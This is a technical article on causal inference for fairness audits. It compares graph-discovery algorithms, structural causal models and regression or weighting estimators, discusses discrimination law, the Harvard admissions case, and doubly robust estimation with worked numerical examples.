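*Causal Humility* (2026) shows how much the choice of algorithm can matter. It applies three well-known methods for learning a graph, PC, FCI and GES, to the Adult census data. The resulting graphs differ in the number and direction of their arrows and in the routes from sex and race to income. The PC graph contains several routes through which sex might affect income. The GES graph has far fewer arrows, which would support a narrower set of claims about race. FCI, which allows for hidden common causes, leaves many of the relevant directions undecided. An auditor who ran only one of these algorithms could present its graph as what the data showed.

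*Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) proposes auditing a model against a set of causal graphs. Experts list the arrows that must or must not exist, an algorithm generates many graphs that fit the list, and the auditor reports confidence bounds for the result and a measure of how much the graphs disagree. This shows uncertainty that a single verdict would leave out. But the bounds cover only the graphs in the set, so they can't account for an error in the experts' list.

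Chikahara reduces the uncertainty by grouping variables into clusters and learning only the arrows between clusters, which takes far fewer tests. Some arrows remain undecided, so the method lists every set of variables that might be the right one to adjust for. It then trains a prediction model to limit the worst unfairness across those sets. It measures unfairness as a distance between the predictions people would get if an intervention set their protected attributes to different values. The method assumes faithfulness, no hidden confounders, and no causal cycles among clusters.

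| Data and model | Accuracy (AUC) | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, no fairness constraint | 0.874 | 0.030 |
| Adult, Chikahara's method | 0.829 | 0.014 |
| German credit, no fairness constraint | 0.762 | 0.173 |
| German credit, Chikahara's method | 0.760 | 0.065 |

Two rival methods that learn arrows between individual variables scored 0.015 on Adult, so the clusters made little difference there. On the German data, the better rival scored 0.082, so the clusters had a clearer advantage. The true graphs are unknown for both datasets. Chikahara measured unfairness using graphs from earlier studies, so the scores depend on how accurate those graphs are. An auditor could use the list of possible adjustment sets without training anything, and report the highest and lowest effects it gives.

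Averaging or combining graphs assumes that one of them is true. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes a causal graph as representing a worldview, and people with different worldviews may have to judge the same applicants. In *Implementing Causal Perception*, Álvarez (2026) simulates two credit officers whose causal graphs differ by one arrow. Only the first officer's model lets gender affect credit risk directly. Álvarez fits both models to 700 applicants in the German credit data and uses each to decide on the other 300, approving anyone whose predicted chance of being a good risk is at least 70 percent.

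| | First officer | Second officer |
|---|---|---|
| Women approved | 24% | 43.8% |
| Men approved | 83.3% | 60.8% |
| Gap, women minus men | −0.594 | −0.170 |
| Effect of setting everyone's gender | −0.450 | +0.097 |
| Accuracy (AUC) | 0.563 | 0.555 |

The officers disagreed on 65 of the 300 applicants (21.7 percent). Álvarez concludes that bias depends on the causal model of the person assessing it, and that preferring one officer's model over another's is a normative judgement.

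The data bear on this disagreement, so that conclusion is only partly right. Removing the arrow implies that gender and credit risk are unrelated once the other variables are known, which can be tested. The first model's coefficient for gender is 0.383, about two standard errors from zero, so the records slightly support the first officer's view. Both models predict barely better than guessing. The large gap in approvals probably arises because most predictions fall close to the 70 percent threshold, where a shift of a few points reverses many decisions. With better predictors, the same disagreement might change far fewer decisions.

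### Software for SCM audits

Plečko and Bareinboim's R package faircause estimates the effects in the standard fairness model. Two newer Python tools use the same model. Mahajan's CausalFairnessInAction divides a gap into direct, indirect and spurious parts, does the same for error rates, and tests individual counterfactual fairness. FairMind, by Berarducci and colleagues, calculates the effects and passes them to a language model, which writes a report for non-specialists. In both Python tools, the user decides which variables are confounders and which are mediators.

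Their results for the effect of gender on income in the Adult data, in percentage points, show how much depends on that decision:

| Analysis | Confounders | Mediators | Raw gap | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalFairnessInAction | Country | Education, occupation | 20.3 | 16.5 |
| FairMind, first example | Education | Weekly hours | about 19 | about 16 |
| FairMind, second example | Relationship, country | Weekly hours, occupation | 17.4 | −0.5 |

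The first two analyses attribute most of the gap to the direct effect of gender. In the third, 97 percent of the gap is spurious, which Berarducci and colleagues read as showing no substantial discrimination. That reading is hard to accept, because a confounder must be something the attribute doesn't affect, and gender affects the relationship column, which records married people as husbands or wives. The column also nearly determines a married person's gender, so overlap fails. FairMind starts every count at one instead of zero, so a combination with no real people gets an even split between high and low incomes. The estimate for a female husband is therefore largely an artefact of the software. Education is also a poor confounder in the first example, because gender can affect what people study.

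FairMind's two raw gaps also differ, although a raw gap doesn't depend on confounders or mediators. The smoothing may be responsible, or the examples may have used different records. Auditors should calculate the raw gap by hand and compare it with the software's figure before interpreting any part of the gap.

CausalFairnessInAction has a similar inconsistency. Mahajan applied it to a model that predicts law students' grades, with no confounders, and found a gap of 0.978 between white and Black students, of which 0.554 was direct. In the individual test, changing a student's race altered the predicted grade by only 0.001. Without confounders, the individual effects must average to the raw gap, so the two results can't both be right under the same causal model, although Mahajan takes them to show that a model can be fair to individuals and unfair to groups. The individual test appears to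 refit the predictor in each simulated world, which may explain the difference.

The package also has to leave out mediators when it divides error rates into separate effects, because the data don't determine those effects when mediators are present. On the Adult data, the refitted model then predicted a low income for everyone, so there was nothing to divide. Mahajan acknowledges that users can disagree about whether a result is valid because they lack methods for ruling out competing graphs.

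## When the three estimates coincide and when they answer different questions

For the invented employer, outcome regression and propensity weighting both gave mean hiring rates of 0.45 for men and 0.30 for women, while the structural causal model (SCM) gave 0.50 and 0.25. The estimates differ because the SCM allowed experience to change with sex and the other two methods did not. An SCM with its arrows drawn differently gives 0.45 and 0.30, and regression and weighting give 0.50 and 0.25 if the auditor leaves experience out.

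### Why the numbers match

Let nₓ be the number of people with covariates x, nₐₓ the number of those in group a, and Ȳₐₓ their average outcome. Suppose the covariates take a limited number of values, every group includes someone at each of those values, and every model is saturated.

A saturated outcome model predicts each cell's own average. Outcome regression averages these predictions over all n people:

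(1/n) Σᵢ μ̂(a, Xᵢ) = Σₓ (nₓ/n) Ȳₐₓ.

A saturated propensity model gives people with covariates x a probability nₐₓ/nₓ of belonging to group a, so each member of that cell has a weight of nₓ/nₐₓ. The outcomes in the cell add up to nₐₓȲₐₓ, and the weighted average is

(1/n) Σₓ (nₓ/nₐₓ) nₐₓȲₐₓ = Σₓ (nₓ/n) Ȳₐₓ.

In an SCM where the covariates precede the attribute, the equations for X don't contain A. Setting A to a therefore doesn't change the share of people at each value x, which is nₓ/n, and the outcome equation gives those people an average outcome of Ȳₐₓ. Averaging over everyone gives the same sum, Σₓ (nₓ/n)Ȳₐₓ.

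This SCM suits an audit of perceived sex because an applicant's experience is fixed before the recruiter reads the name. Men and women can still differ in experience because of earlier causes, which the graph represents with a two-headed arrow.

The equality is arithmetic, so it holds in any file without empty cells. If the employer also values a licence that the file omits, all three procedures give the same wrong answer. An auditor therefore can't use a saturated weighting to confirm a saturated regression, because the two are the same calculation.

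For a within-group mean, the share of group a′ with covariate value x replaces nₓ/n. DiNardo (2002), in *Propensity Score Reweighting and Changes in Wage Distributions*, proves this version with two years in place of two sexes. The goal is to estimate what the average wage would have been in 2002 if the workforce had kept its 1979 characteristics. An analyst can fit a regression to the 2002 workers and apply it to the 1979 workers' characteristics, or weight the 2002 workers by the odds that someone with their characteristics comes from the 1979 sample. With one categorical covariate and no empty cells, both methods give the same answer.

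With several covariates and unsaturated models, the two procedures can differ, though DiNardo expects them to stay close if the propensity model is flexible enough. Empty cells can also affect the comparison in only one direction. DiNardo cites a study of wealth in which researchers could generally find white people to match any Black person in the sample, but not the reverse.

Even where the means agree, weighting has one practical advantage over a regression for the average outcome. The same weights also give the whole distribution of outcomes, so a pay auditor can estimate how many women would earn below a certain wage if the employer paid them as it pays men.

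### Linear regression as a weighting estimator

The two procedures are related even when the models are not saturated. Kline (2011), in *Oaxaca-Blinder as a Reweighting Estimator*, showed that fitting a separate linear regression to each group amounts to a form of propensity weighting. To estimate E[Y(man) | A = woman], the analyst fits a regression to the men and evaluates it at the women's average covariates, x̄. Least squares makes this estimate a weighted sum of the men's outcomes, Σ ωᵢYᵢ, with weights

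ωᵢ = x̄′ (Σⱼ xⱼxⱼ′)⁻¹ xᵢ.

Both sums run over the men, and x includes a constant. The weights depend only on covariates and add up to 1. They make the men's weighted average of every covariate in the regression exactly equal to the women's average.

In the invented data, the formula gives each highly experienced man a weight of 0.000625 and each other man a weight of 0.00375. These weights exactly equal the odds of being a woman, 0.25 and 1.5, divided by 400, because any function of a two-valued covariate is linear.

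With more values, the regression weights are the best straight-line approximation to the correct odds weights. Kline concludes that the estimator is doubly robust, meaning that, given unconfoundedness, it is consistent if men's average outcomes are linear in the covariates, or if the odds of being a woman are linear in the covariates and the groups overlap. This offers limited reassurance because, as Kline also points out, both linear models may be only rough approximations.

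Because the weights implied by a linear regression lie on a straight line, they can also be negative. Suppose that equal numbers of men have 0, 10 and 20 years' experience, while 80 percent of women have none and 20 percent have 10 years. To match the women, the three groups of men need weights of 80, 20 and 0 percent. The regression weights them 73.3, 33.3 and −6.7 percent. Both sets of weights give an average experience of two years, but under the regression, each extra job for a man with 20 years' experience lowers the estimate of how women would do if the employer treated them as men.

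Kline found many negative weights when applying the method to a job-training programme. The estimated effect on earnings was nevertheless $1,701, close to the $1,785 from a randomised comparison.

Similar results hold for other estimators. *Notes on Causation, Comparison, and Regression* (2023) explains that the usual single regression, with one coefficient for the group, also compares weighted samples, and that software can display the weights. *Augmented balancing weights as linear regression* (2023) starts from weighting and shows that when the weights are linear in the covariates, the weighted average equals the least-squares coefficients multiplied by the covariate averages those weights produce.

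Słoczyński, Uysal and Wooldridge (2023), in *Covariate Balancing and the Equivalence of Weighting and Doubly Robust Estimators*, show that ordinary weighting and two doubly robust estimators give numerically identical results when propensity scores are estimated with a particular method that forces the covariates to balance. Agreement between methods in an audit is therefore reassuring only if they could have produced different estimates.

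### What happens to experience

The running results fall into two rows:

| Experience | Mean if all men | Mean if all women | Difference | Regression or weighting | SCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 | Adjust for experience | Experience precedes sex |
| Responds to sex | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Leave experience out | Sex affects experience |

The first row is for an audit of perceived sex and the second for an audit of sex from birth, assuming that sex doesn't influence who applies.

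To estimate a total effect by regression or weighting, the auditor adjusts for confounders and omits every mediator. In the invented data, this gives the raw hiring rates. In an audit of race, the auditor might adjust for age and birthplace but not for education.

An SCM in which sex affects experience can also produce the first row if the auditor sets sex to "man" only in the hiring equation. Changing the name on a finished CV does the same thing. The resulting 15 points are a direct effect, averaged over everyone's actual experience.

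### De Lara's example

The same divergence appears in a linear model with correct specification and unlimited data. De Lara (2023), in *A clarification on the links between potential outcomes and do-interventions*, considers applicants of whom half are women (A = 0) and half are men (A = 1):

X = A + U_X

Y = A + X + U_Y.

X is experience, Y is the application's score, and the noise terms are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1.

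An auditor who adjusts for experience finds that, at experience level x, women score x on average and men score x + 1. Average experience across everyone is 1/2, so the estimated means are 1/2 for women and 3/2 for men.

Weighting gives the same means. The probability that someone with experience x is a man is 1/(1 + exp(1/2 − x)), which logistic regression can represent exactly. The weights bring average experience to 1/2 in both groups, which determines each group's average score.

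An auditor who uses the SCM sets A to 0 in both equations. Experience and the score then both average 0. With A set to 1, experience averages 1 and the score averages 2, so the effect is 2 instead of 1.

If A raises the score by α through experience and by β directly, adjusting for experience gives the direct effect, β, and the SCM gives the total effect, α + β. The estimates differ because they measure different effects, so more applicants or a better model would not remove the difference.

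The two can also support opposite verdicts. Suppose α is 1 and β is −1, so recruiters give women a bonus that exactly offsets their lower experience. The SCM then gives a mean of 0 for both sexes. Adjusting for experience gives 1/2 for women and −1/2 for men, which looks like discrimination against men. De Lara observes that an auditor who judges fairness by the total effect is implicitly asking recruiters to compensate for inequalities in society.

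De Lara interprets U_X as hidden merit or effort. A woman with the same experience as a man has one more unit of U_X on average, because she reached that experience without the advantage that men have. Had she been male from birth, she would have had one more unit of experience. So if Y(man) means her score had she been male from birth, unconfoundedness given experience fails. The means of 1/2 and 3/2 are wrong only if someone presents them as means under that definition.

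### The theorem behind it

De Lara's general result has five conditions:

- Overlap holds at every value of X.
- The SCM has no causal cycles and reproduces the observed data.
- The outcome does not affect the attribute or the covariates.
- The noise in the outcome equation is independent of the noise in the other equations.
- The potential outcomes satisfy consistency and unconfoundedness given X.

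Write the outcome equation as Y = f(A, X, U_Y). Under these conditions, the potential outcome that regression and weighting describe has the same distribution as

f(a, X, U_Y),

whereas the outcome of the intervention do(A = a) is

f(a, X(a), U_Y),

where X(a) is the value the covariates take when A is set to a. The only difference is between X and X(a). If the attribute does not affect the covariates, X(a) is the same as X and the means must agree. If it does affect them, the means agree only in special cases, for example when the outcome doesn't respond to the covariates at all.

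The theorem guarantees agreement only for one potential outcome at a time. That is enough for the averages in an audit, but not for the difference between a person's two outcomes. De Lara constructs two models with identical means. Being a man adds exactly 1 to everybody's score in the first model and an amount that varies from person to person in the second. An auditor who knows both means still doesn't know how many women lost a job because of their sex.

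The fourth condition matters more for the direct effect than for the total effect. If a hidden trait influences both experience and the score, adjusting for experience no longer isolates β in the linear example, but the total effect is still α + β.

De Lara accepts both definitions as legitimate but objects to fairness surveys that use one notation for both. De Lara cites Khademi and Qureshi, whose weighting studies adjust for characteristics that sex or race may affect, among the researchers whose potential outcomes generally differ from the SCM's. De Lara does not say which definition researchers should prefer, but an auditor has to choose one, and in a discrimination case the law limits the choice.

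### Disparate treatment and the direct effect

Plečko and Bareinboim link disparate treatment to the direct effect on the basis of a comparison in US law between the complainant and a similarly situated person outside the protected class. They read this comparison as holding everything but the attribute constant.

EU law makes a similar comparison. The 2006 directive on equal treatment of men and women at work defines direct discrimination as treating one person less favourably on grounds of sex than another "is, has been or would be treated in a comparable situation". The words "would be" allow a comparison with a hypothetical man, so a woman can bring a claim even if no man applied.

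The legal and statistical categories do not match exactly. An employer that adopts an experience requirement to keep women out commits disparate treatment, even though sex has no direct effect on its decisions once experience is held fixed. Similarly, pregnancy would be a mediator between sex and rejection in a causal graph, but the EU's Court of Justice held in the 1990 *Dekker* case that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct discrimination. US law also treats pregnancy discrimination as sex discrimination. An auditor who adjusted for pregnancy would therefore exclude this unlawful discrimination from the estimated effect of sex.

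A direct effect is not proof of intent either, because even a correct average doesn't establish why the employer rejected a particular woman.

### Disparate impact and the routes through mediators

Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice, such as rewarding experience, disadvantages a group. It resembles an indirect effect more than a total effect, because the total effect also includes any unequal treatment of equally experienced people.

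If the employer in the invented data began treating women exactly as it treats men, women's hiring rate would rise to 0.375, compared with 0.50 for men. The impact ratio would be 0.75, still below the four-fifths threshold, and z would be about 3.9. The remaining gap of 12.5 percentage points comes entirely from the reward for experience, so ending the unequal treatment would not by itself resolve a disparate impact claim.

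The employer could reply that the job requires experience. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) describes the established US test, under which the plaintiff must show that a specific policy caused a significant disparity. The employer must then show that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose, and the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists. EU law also allows a neutral practice that disadvantages one sex if it has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. Neither test requires proof that the employer intended the disadvantage.

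The US government now disputes this. In June 2026 the Justice Department announced that its Office of Legal Counsel considers the EEOC's disparate impact guidelines unconstitutional. The office argues that the guidelines pressure employers into racial discrimination by making them liable for unequal outcomes regardless of their likely intent. The office would instead use disparate impact to detect intentional discrimination, according to the passage quoted in Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026).

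Knappenberger reports three further proposals. An employer would only have to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose. Plaintiffs would have to show that the practice itself, rather than external factors or other practices, caused the disparity. They would also have to identify a less problematic alternative that serves the employer equally well.

The causal requirement is hard to apply to a hiring gap that passes through experience. In an SCM, this indirect effect needs two arrows, one from sex to experience and one from experience to hiring. The employer controls only the second, but setting either arrow's effect to zero removes the whole indirect effect. A defendant can blame the external factors that left women with less experience, and a plaintiff can blame the employer's decision to reward experience. Both descriptions are correct, so a court can't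 decide the case from the estimate alone.

The opinion has not changed the statute. According to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, the opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor legislation. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) adds that private claims and state-law claims remain available.

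Federal enforcement has nevertheless retreated. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) traces this to a 2025 executive order and says the new Justice Department opinion makes it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. According to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026), the department stopped treating school policies that disproportionately harm one group as discriminatory in July, unless the discrimination is intentional.

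A US auditor therefore has good reason to report both effects. The direct effect is closer to what federal agencies now look for, but the part that passes through mediators still matters in private and state cases and for employers with staff in the EU.

### Sorting the mediators

When there are several mediators, an auditor can usually adjust for some and not others. Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022), in *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning*, divide mediators into explaining variables, which can justify a disparity, and proxies, which can't. In their example, an employer may favour one political group because its members do more community service, which is relevant to the post, but not because of where they live. An auditor following this distinction would adjust for community service but not home address, so any effect through the address would count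 as discrimination.

Binkyte and colleagues suggest that experts in the field should decide which mediators are explaining variables. They also propose that a path with several mediators is justified if at least one of them is an explaining variable. That rule is too permissive, because an employer that had long promoted men faster could justify the resulting gap by pointing to experience.

### The personal rating at Harvard

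The best-known dispute over a covariate of this kind arose in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, which went to trial in 2018. The plaintiffs accused the university of discriminating against Asian American applicants. The two sides' experts, economists Peter Arcidiacono for the plaintiffs and David Card for Harvard, both fitted regressions to the university's admissions records.

Harvard's admissions staff rated applicants on academic, extracurricular, athletic and personal qualities. The personal rating drew on essays, letters of recommendation and interviews, and covered traits such as kindness and courage. On average, Asian American applicants had stronger academic ratings than white applicants but weaker personal ratings.

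Arcidiacono left out the personal rating, arguing that race had influenced it, and found a statistically significant penalty for Asian American applicants. Card included it, arguing that it held information about applicants that no other variable captured, and found no significant penalty. The models differed in other ways, such as whether they covered recruited athletes and the children of alumni, but removing the personal rating from Card's model was enough to produce a significant penalty.

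Suppose, for example, that white and Asian American applicants have equal academic records, and staff give a strong personal rating to 30 percent of the white applicants and 20 percent of the Asian American applicants. The college admits 20 percent of those with a strong rating and 5 percent of the others, whatever their race. It therefore admits 9.5 percent of the white applicants and 8 percent of the Asian American applicants. The estimated gap is 1.5 percentage points if the model omits the rating and zero if it includes it.

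The admissions table is consistent with two explanations of the ratings. If staff gave lower ratings because they saw that an applicant was Asian American, the rating is a mediator and the effect of perceived race on admission is 1.5 points. If the ratings accurately reflect essays and letters already in the file, staff treated equivalent files equally and the effect is zero. In that case, if we left the rating out, we would attribute to the admissions office differences that existed before it opened the file.

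In practice the rating probably mixed the two. Based on timing, the auditor should adjust for the letters, which came before staff perceived the applicant's race, but not for the rating, which came after. But the letters were not coded as numbers, so the models could account for them mainly through the rating, and leaving it out would discard most of the available information about the letters. The auditor could report estimates with and without the rating, then have new readers score a sample of files with the applicants' race concealed as far as possible, to see whether the difference in ratings persists.

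Even that would not show whether the recommendation letters were fair. The trial judge, who ruled for Harvard in 2019, thought recommendations from teachers and counsellors might explain part of the difference in ratings. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2020. The Supreme Court found Harvard's use of race in admissions unlawful in 2023 without choosing between the two economists' models.

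## What happens when a model is wrong

Two analysts who agree on the estimand and the covariates can still report different effects if one fits a model of the wrong form. For example, across all 1,000 invented applicants, with experience held fixed, the correct mean hiring rates are 0.45 for men and 0.30 for women, so the effect of perceived sex is −0.15 (women minus men).

### One wrong model at a time

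Suppose the auditor fits a linear regression with one coefficient for sex and one for experience. This additive model forces the estimated gap between men and women to be the same at both levels of experience, although the true gaps are 20 and 10 points.

| Applicants | Actual hiring rate | Additive prediction | Actual minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, high experience | 0.60 | 0.588 | +0.012 |
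| Men, low experience | 0.30 | 0.324 | −0.024 |
| Women, high experience | 0.40 | 0.448 | −0.048 |
| Women, low experience | 0.20 | 0.184 | +0.016 |

Averaged over everyone, the predictions are 0.456 for men and 0.316 for women, so the gap is −0.14. Least squares weights each level by its number of people times e(X)(1 − e(X)), which is 500 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 80 at high experience and 500 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 120 at low. The sex coefficient is therefore

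(80 × −0.20 + 120 × −0.10) / 200 = −0.14.

These are the overlap weights, so −0.14 is correct for the overlap population but not for all 1,000 applicants. The error is larger within each group, because the model estimates 14 points for both, while the correct figures are 12.5 for the women and 16.7 for the men.

Logistic regression without an interaction does little better, with means of 0.454 and 0.309 and a gap of −0.144.

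Ordinary checks could easily miss the problem. The additive predictions average exactly 0.50 for the actual men and 0.25 for the actual women, so each group's average looks right. A test of whether the gap differs between the two levels of experience gives a z of only about 1.5. In a file of this size the mistake hardly matters, because the error is one point and the standard error is 3.4 points. With 100,000 applicants hired at the same rates, the standard error would be about 0.34 points, and the same one-point error would be about three times the standard error.

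Suppose the outcome model is right but the auditor uses weighting, with a propensity model that ignores experience. Everyone's propensity score is then 0.4, so all women get the same weight and so do all men. The estimates are the raw rates, 0.50 and 0.25, and the gap is −0.25. This error is ten times that of the additive regression, but the comparison is unfair because a regression that left out experience would also give −0.25. The error is also much easier to catch, because the standardised difference in experience is still 0.92 after weighting, the same as before.

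### Why a structural causal model has more to get wrong

If experience precedes sex in the causal graph, a structural causal model (SCM) with an additive hiring equation gives the same 0.456 and 0.316 as the regression. If sex affects experience, the additive equation still gives the correct total effect of −0.25, because its predictions for each sex average to that sex's actual hiring rate. But it splits this total incorrectly into a direct effect of −0.14, which is the sex coefficient, and an indirect effect of −0.11. The indirect effect is the coefficient for high experience, 0.264, multiplied by −5/12, the difference between women's and men's probabilities of having high experience.

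The correct split is −0.167 and −0.083 if the employer's treatment changes first, or −0.125 and −0.125 if experience changes first. The order makes no difference in the additive model because its equation leaves out the interaction. An auditor who tested the model by comparing its total effect with the raw gap would find an exact match.

If the auditor omits sex from the experience equation, the model predicts high experience for half of each sex. The estimated indirect effect is then zero and the estimated total effect is −0.15, even if the hiring equation is correct.

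Each additional mediator can add another equation. A model of education, first job, promotions, experience and hiring has five, and an error in the education equation carries through to everything that depends on education. Grouping the mediators, as in the standard fairness model, removes some of these equations but not all of the extra work. In the formulas in Plečko and Bareinboim's lecture slides, a robust estimate of E[Y(woman)] needs two fitted models, one for the outcome and one for the propensity score. A robust estimate of E[Y(woman, M(man))], the mean behind the direct effect, needs four: the propensity score with the mediators, the propensity score without them, the outcome, and the average of the outcome predictions given the confounders.

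Jackson, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation Strategies for Causal Decomposition Analysis with Allowability Specifications*, face the same difficulty in health research. They ask how much of a disparity would remain if an intervention removed the disparity in one of its causes. In their example, the outcome is uncontrolled high blood pressure and the cause is whether doctors step up treatment. The equivalent in hiring is to give women the same distribution of experience as men. If experience is only high or low, the auditor has to estimate one share, here two thirds. If it is measured in years, the auditor may have to model a whole distribution within groups of applicants who are alike on the characteristics the auditor considers fair to hold fixed.

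Many estimators fail if that distribution is wrong, including some that tolerate other errors. Jackson and colleagues propose "bridging" estimators that build an artificial sample from values in the data instead of modelling the distribution. They also suggest checks that an analyst can run before seeing any result, such as comparing the weighted covariates with the distribution they should match.

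### Combining an outcome model and a propensity model

An auditor can use a propensity model to correct the outcome model. Suppose μ̂(woman, X) is the predicted hiring rate of someone treated as a woman. The average prediction is wrong by the average of Y(woman) − μ̂(woman, X) over all applicants. We see this error only for the actual women, but weighting them by 1/ê(X) lets them stand in for everyone. Adding the weighted error to the regression estimate gives

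(1/n) Σᵢ { μ̂(woman, Xᵢ) + [1(Aᵢ = woman) / ê(Xᵢ)] × [Yᵢ − μ̂(woman, Xᵢ)] }.

This is the augmented inverse-probability weighted (AIPW) estimator. *Demystifying Double Robustness* (Kang and Schafer, 2007) traces it to 1976 work on sample surveys by Cassel, Särndal and Wretman. Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao independently proposed a more general version in 1994.

For fixed fitted models, the expected error of the estimator is

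E{ [e(X)/ê(X) − 1] × [μ(woman, X) − μ̂(woman, X)] }.

The first factor is zero if the propensity model is right, and the second is zero if the outcome model is right, so the estimator is doubly robust. The invented data give these results:

| Outcome model | Propensity model | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated | Uses experience | 0.45 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| Saturated | Ignores experience | 0.45 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
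| Additive | Uses experience | 0.45 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| Additive | Ignores experience | 0.456 | 0.316 | −0.14 |

In the third row, the additive model's error for the 100 highly experienced women is −0.048 and their weight is 5, so they contribute −24. The other 300 women have an error of +0.016 and a weight of 1.67, so they contribute +8. These sum to −16, and the correction of −16/1,000 = −0.016 lowers the women's mean from 0.316 to 0.300. For men the correction is −0.006.

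When both models are wrong, the correction is zero, because the additive model's errors average to zero within each sex and everyone of the same sex has the same weight. The result is better than the −0.25 from weighting alone, but only by luck. If the propensity model instead gave highly experienced applicants a score of 0.05 when the correct score is 0.2, highly experienced women would have a weight of 20, the women's mean would fall to 0.228 and the gap would be −0.221. That estimate is worse than the one from the additive regression without the correction. Dividing the correction by the sum of the weights instead of by 1,000 reduces the error, giving a gap of −0.168.

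### Targeted maximum likelihood

Targeted maximum likelihood estimation (TMLE), which van der Laan and Rubin developed in 2006, puts the correction inside the outcome model. The analyst adjusts the predictions until the weighted errors average to zero, then averages the adjusted predictions over everyone. In a simple linear version, the adjustment is a constant divided by the propensity score. For the invented women, the constant that works is −0.0048:

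- At high experience, the prediction changes from 0.448 to 0.448 − 0.0048/0.2 = 0.424.
- At low experience, it changes from 0.184 to 0.184 − 0.0048/0.6 = 0.176.

The average of 0.30 is correct, although both predictions are wrong. For yes-or-no outcomes, analysts usually make the adjustment on the logistic scale, which keeps the estimated hiring rate between 0 and 1. An AIPW estimate can fall outside that range.

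A simpler alternative is to fit the outcome regression with inverse propensity weights. If the propensity scores are correct, the additive model fitted this way gives 0.45 and 0.30, because the weighted sample has equal numbers of people at each level of experience.

### Cross-fitting

Flexible machine-learning models create a further problem for these corrections. A model that had memorised the hiring file would have almost no error on it, so the correction would be close to zero even if the model predicted badly for new applicants. Cross-fitting avoids this:

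1. Divide the file at random into, say, five parts.
2. Fit the outcome and propensity models on four of them.
3. Use the fitted models to calculate the prediction and correction for each person in the fifth part.
4. Repeat until every part has been the one left out, then average over the whole file.

Double machine learning combines this procedure with a formula such as AIPW that is Neyman-orthogonal, meaning that small errors in the fitted models have no first-order effect on the estimate. The expected error above is a product, so halving both models' errors cuts it to about a quarter. Each model's error can therefore shrink fairly slowly as the file grows. With 10,000 records, the sampling error of an average is on the order of 1/√10,000 = 0.01, and two models with errors of around 0.1 each would contribute about as much (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). The usual confidence intervals require this product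 to shrink faster than the sampling error as records are added.

*Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (Rudoler, Asemota and Hooker, 2026) warns that double robustness protects the estimate better than the confidence interval. If one model stays wrong however much data there is, the estimate can still approach the right value, but a nominal 95 percent interval may contain that value less than 95 percent of the time.

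The formula also has to suit the estimand. Flachaire and Picard derive two AIPW formulas for decomposing a gap, one with a separate outcome model for each group and one with a single model that omits the group. The first is orthogonal for most reference outcomes, including the men's rates. In the invented example, it corrects the additive model's estimate for women treated as men from 0.39 to the correct 0.375. Neumark's reference, which mixes the two groups' outcomes according to the propensity score, requires the second formula. The conditions for orthogonality are mutually exclusive, so an auditor who switches between these two references without changing the formula loses the protection against model errors. Neumark's reference also avoids dividing by small propensity scores, but it defines a different estimand from the men's rates.

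Rudoler and colleagues use targeted learning, the broader framework behind TMLE, for another estimand. They calculate the average outcome at each level of the covariates with both groups combined, then compare the average of these rates between groups. For the invented employer, the combined rates are 0.56 and 0.24, which average 0.453 over the men and 0.32 over the women. The difference, 13.3 points, is the part of the raw 25-point gap that experience accounts for under Neumark's reference, and the remaining 11.7 points are Neumark's unexplained part. The 13.3 and the earlier 15 are both correct because they measure different quantities, though an auditor who saw them together might suspect a bad model. Rudoler and colleagues state that their estimand is not the effect of changing a person's group.

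### Kang and Schafer's simulation

Real models are rarely exactly right, so Kang and Schafer examined what happens when the outcome model and the propensity model are both slightly wrong. They simulated a population whose average outcome is 210 and hid about half of the outcomes, much as an employer's records lack Y(man) for women. People with recorded outcomes averaged 200 and the others 220. Four independent variables determined both the outcome and the chance that it was recorded, but the analyst saw only distorted versions of them, such as exponentials and cubes.

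The analyst's models looked sound. In a typical sample, the outcome regression explained 81 percent of the variance and its residuals showed no obvious pattern. The predictions from each wrong model had a correlation of about 0.9 with those from the right one. With both models wrong, 1,000 simulated samples of 1,000 people gave these errors:

| Method | Average error | Root mean squared error | Median absolute error |
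|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome regression | −0.84 | 1.72 | 1.15 |
| Normalised weighting | 5.05 | 12.10 | 2.80 |
| AIPW | −21.03 | 157.21 | 5.32 |
| Regression fitted with inverse weights | −2.99 | 3.33 | 2.98 |
| Regression with score categories as covariates | −1.49 | 2.10 | 1.56 |

AIPW worked as the theory predicts when at least one model was right, with a root mean squared error of no more than 1.75. When both were wrong, it was the worst method in the table, and its error rose from 12.96 with 200 people to 157.21 with 1,000. None of the doubly robust methods beat plain regression. AIPW's large errors came mainly from a few people with tiny estimated propensity scores and enormous weights, but it also had the largest median error, which can't be due to a few extreme samples.

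### The replies

Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007), in *Comment*, reran the simulation and found that two of the 1,000 samples accounted for most of AIPW's variance. Removing those two samples cut the variance from about 6,850 to 890. In one of them, a person whose correct weight was about 39 received a weight of 17,068. One AIPW estimate was −2,213, when the true mean was 210.

They then reversed the simulation, hiding the outcomes that had been visible and revealing the others. With both models wrong, regression had a mean squared error of 26.6, compared with 11.5 for AIPW and 9.8 for regression with inverse weights. Unnormalised weighting, by far the worst method in the original version, had the lowest error, at 6.4. This matters for audits because an auditor needs the means of both Y(man) and Y(woman). Y(man) is missing for the women and Y(woman) for the men, so both versions of the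 problem occur in the same data.

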